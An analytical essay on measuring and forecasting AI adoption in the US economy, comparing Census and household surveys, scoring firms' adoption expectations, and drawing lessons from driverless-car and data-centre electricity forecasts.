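*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI, and in a household survey, 41% of workers did. In a survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce.

Allen thinks surveys of AI adoption disagree mainly because some sample firms and others sample workers. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI most. They make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, so counting firms gives a lower figure than counting workers.

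But weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own survey this way and puts AI use at 32% for about the same months. The rest of the gap must come largely from who answers the surveys and what they count as use. An executive may count a pilot project in one department, while the person filling in the Census form may not know about it.

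Payment records give another figure. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses tracked by Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's figure covers only the firms in its own transaction data. A forecast of adoption means little unless readers know which of these measures it predicts.

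### What firms expected and what followed

The Census Bureau's survey asks each firm whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it thinks it will be using AI during the next six months, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the use that firms later report.

| Expectation from | Expected | Outturn about six months later | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% | +16% |
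| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | about 0% |
| September 2025 | about 14% | not comparable | none |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% | +4% |
| April 2026 | at most 23% | 24.6% | −7% or worse |

In the first forecast, from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), firms expected AI use to rise by 1.2 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.3. The last forecast relies on *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), which gives a range of 20% to 23% for expectations between December and May. Even the top of that range was too low by October.

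Highfill and Samuels scored the whole series in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* and describe the same pattern. Adoption was slower than expected, then briefly faster, then close to expectations, which they call a learning curve. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions came within two percentage points of actual use on average. That is a large error when only 5% of firms use AI, because two points is then 40% of actual use.

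Comparing the firms' forecasts with a forecast of no change shows whether they were informative. In February 2024 a no-change forecast would have been 5.4%, which was closer to the actual rate than the firms' forecast was. For the winter of 2025–26 it would have been 18%, and the firms' forecast was much more accurate, so the firms did better when there was more growth to predict.

Firms also have an advantage over traffic forecasters because each firm is predicting its own decision. A firm that expects to use AI within six months may already be negotiating a contract. This helps little in five-year forecasts, which depend on products that do not exist yet.

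The twelve-month series can't support a long-range forecast either. If AI use follows the logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts it, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% implies about 35% in October 2027 and 60% in October 2029. If adoption levels off at 40% of firms instead, the same two measurements imply about 32% and 38%. The two paths will be less than four points apart a year from now.

### Two changes of wording

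The September 2025 forecast has no score because the Census Bureau changed its question that November from asking about AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* estimates that this raised reported adoption from about 10% to 17%, as firms began to report AI in marketing, administration and finance.

The 14% forecast was 27% too low when compared directly with the March 2026 figure of 19.1%. If it is first scaled up to about 24% to account for the jump caused by the rewording, it was 25% too high. The rewording changed the figure by more than the growth that the forecast was supposed to predict.

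The change in the survey question also interrupted a debate about whether AI adoption had peaked. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among the largest firms had slipped from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows the same group at about 30% on the new question in February 2026 and 40% in October. We can't know how the old series would have continued, but the new wording can't explain the growth since the change, because both of these figures use it.

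In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, a normal fluctuation for this series. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% were unsure, compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in unsure answers.

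### The argument for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. The last step is slow because firms must reorganise their work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, partly because owners had to redesign them around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, rules and liability slow adoption further.

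Early household data seemed to contradict them. Bick and colleagues found that generative AI had spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer had, and by August 2026 their tracker showed it spreading three times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this measures how many people use AI, not how much they use it. A computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and most early users spent few working hours on it.

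The evidence since then has partly supported them. In the August 2026 survey, people spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI. The estimate for late 2024 was between 1% and 5%, so use could have grown fivefold or hardly at all. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows a firmer trend, with the time saved rising from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours in the year to early 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", since fewer than half of workers use it within most occupations and tasks.

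Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. This resembles the 2011 traffic forecast, which predicted that growth would soon return after it had stopped. But executives would also give these answers if their firms were slowly reorganising to use AI. The forecast can be checked in 2029.

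In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argued that doctors and other professionals in cautious fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It also argued that AI companies can use their own models for research before any outside customer adopts them. At Anthropic, AI went from helping with code to writing most of it within about two years. Slow diffusion elsewhere would limit the economic effects of AI without necessarily slowing AI itself.

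### Hours in the day

The travel-time budget suggested a ceiling for driving, because people have limited time to spend in a car. Chatting with an AI takes time too. In the August 2026 survey, 40.5% of workers used AI, and their use took up 5.3% of all working hours. The average user therefore spent about 13% of working time on it, or five hours in a forty-hour week. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged an hour and a half a week.

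By these numbers, hours of use could grow 19-fold before every worker used AI all day. At 33% a year, the recent growth rate of time saved, that would take about ten years. If work use really has levelled off in 2026, a shortage of hours is not the reason. More likely, much as in Metz's account of shops, people have already found the most useful questions to ask, and each further one is less useful.

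Agents loosen even this distant limit because they can work unsupervised. A person still needs time to set each task and check the result. If that takes ten minutes for each hour of work delegated, one person can direct six hours of work in an hour. If half the results are unusable, which is true by definition for tasks as long as the model's time horizon, three of those hours are useful. The limit rises further as checking gets quicker, and it could disappear if people let AI do the checking.

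The surveys would miss much of this growth. A household survey would record the ten minutes, and the Census Bureau counts a firm with one chatbot and a firm with a thousand agents as one user each. Allen suggests looking at tokens, the fragments of text that models process and companies charge for. He notes that a few activities, such as software engineering, might use enough tokens to justify the investment in AI, but that researchers have barely begun to measure this.

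### Driverless cars

The driverless car was the first widely forecast machine that would do a skilled job without supervision. Its forecasters in the 2010s gave dates.

| Forecast | By | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a small service in 2018 with staff at the wheel, and without them in 2020 |
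| Ford, 2016: a mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless car venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be driverless | 2021 | Nearly all had drivers |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: private car ownership will all but end in big American cities | 2025 | It did not |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million driverless taxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

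Every forecast came from a company that was selling the idea or raising money for it, but the companies also misjudged how much work remained after a car could drive well most of the time. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 90 million miles. If a driverless car has a chance p of a fatal crash in each mile, the probability of n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n = 3/p. A company's cars would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

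Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of this gap between what a system can do and what people can trust it to do. Mistakes do less harm in most office work, since a person can correct a report before anyone acts on it. The comparison with driverless cars fits agents best where an error is expensive or hard to undo.

Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to about 400,000 early in 2026, doubling every seven months. This growth suggests that it was premature to give up on self-driving cars in 2022. If an average ride is five miles, that is about 100 million miles a year, or 0.003% of American driving. At the same pace, Waymo would reach 1% around the end of 2030. The companies' forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive were wrong by a decade or more, and it is too early to say whether the cars will become common. The British transport department's Technology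 Scenario still assumes that half of cars will drive themselves by 2047.

### The internet and the coal

Forecasts of power use have a long and poor record. Measured power use, though, looks like a natural check on claims about how much work AI does, because meters record the electricity that computers use whether or not a person is watching.

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of American electricity, that all computing used 13%, and that computing could reach half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, checked the arithmetic with colleagues and found the internet figure about eight times too high. One cause was that Huber and Mills had assumed a desktop computer with its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, when a typical machine and its screen drew between 100 and 200. Because their starting level was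 wrong, the forecast would have been wrong even with a correct growth rate.

The laboratory's own forecasts for American data centres have missed in both directions. The unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours.

| Forecast published | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | over 100 TWh in 2011 on current trends | 58 TWh in 2014 |
| 2016 | about 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 |
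| 2024 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 | 176 TWh in 2023 |

The 2007 forecast extended a period of fast growth, and the 2016 forecast extended a flat period, just before each ended. British forecasters made the same two mistakes in the opposite order. Estimates of past electricity use also changed. In 2016 the laboratory estimated that data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014, but by 2024 it had cut that estimate to 58 TWh.

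Computing grew rapidly while data centres' electricity use was nearly flat. Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much work in 2018 as in 2010 on only 6% more electricity. Operators had moved work from half-idle machines into large, efficient centres. Electricity data can therefore fail to show a boom in computing, just as a survey of hours can.

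The 2024 range implies growth of 13% to 27% a year. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency forecast that data centres and cryptocurrencies would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2026, and many news reports quoted the top figure. In April 2025 it estimated that data centres alone had used 415 TWh in 2024 and would use about 945 TWh in 2030, which is growth of 15% a year. At that rate they would use about 550 TWh in 2026. Adding the 160 TWh that the agency expected for cryptocurrencies gives 710 TWh, which is inside the earlier range but well below its middle. The agency's cases for data centres in 2035 run from 700 to 1,700 TWh, depending mostly on how far AI spreads and how efficient chips become.

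### Counting the same data centre several times

Grid operators forecast electricity demand by adding up the connections that customers request. A developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for power and build only where it gets an answer first. If a developer asks four utilities for 1 GW each and all four put it in their forecasts, the national total includes 4 GW for a single data centre. Even if each utility halves the request, the total is still 2 GW, twice the correct figure.

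This probably explains part of the rise in American utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand. The total, compiled by the consultancy Grid Strategies, went from 23 GW in the 2022 forecasts to 128 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. The firm judged the data-centre part of the 2025 figure about 25 GW too high compared with market analysts' expectations.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has tried to correct for data centres using less power than they request. Its utilities' requests implied a peak of about 218 GW in 2031, more than two and a half times the state's record. Data centres already connected drew about half of what they had asked for, so ERCOT applied that discount and some delay to the new requests and got about 145 GW. Because the discount is based on existing data centres, it may be too large for a new generation of AI data centres that run closer to full power.

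Charging data centres for the capacity they request is a more direct test of whether they expect to use it. In 2025 AEP Ohio, a utility, obtained permission to make new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years, whether they use it or not. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. British road forecasters had no such test, because motorists did not have to reserve road space years ahead and pay for it even if they never used it.

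### Whether data centres create their own use

New roads induce traffic, and spare computing capacity could similarly induce its own use. Most of a data centre's cost comes before it opens, and its chips lose value within a few years, so an owner with idle chips will cut prices until somebody uses them. Electricity use will then match the capacity, and the forecast behind it will look accurate, even if few customers would have paid the price investors expected.

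Elasticity measures how much the use of computing grows when it gets cheaper. If the electricity needed for a task halves and people run twice as many tasks, power use stays the same and the elasticity is 1. Above 1, greater efficiency raises power use. From 2010 to 2018, the electricity used per unit of computing work fell about 6.1-fold, while the amount of work grew 6.5-fold. That gives an elasticity of 1.03 if cheaper computing caused all the growth, and less if people would have wanted more computing anyway. AI use may respond more strongly, because an agent can use more computing without taking anybody's time.

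Prices can help to distinguish induced use from existing demand. British drivers pay no toll on most roads, so a full motorway is weak evidence of how much they value their journeys, but data centres charge their customers. If data centres fill up while prices hold steady, customers wanted the capacity at roughly the expected price. If they fill up only after steep price cuts that exceed the fall in costs, the new capacity induced the use, and investors will see this in their revenue before grid operators can see it in metered electricity use.
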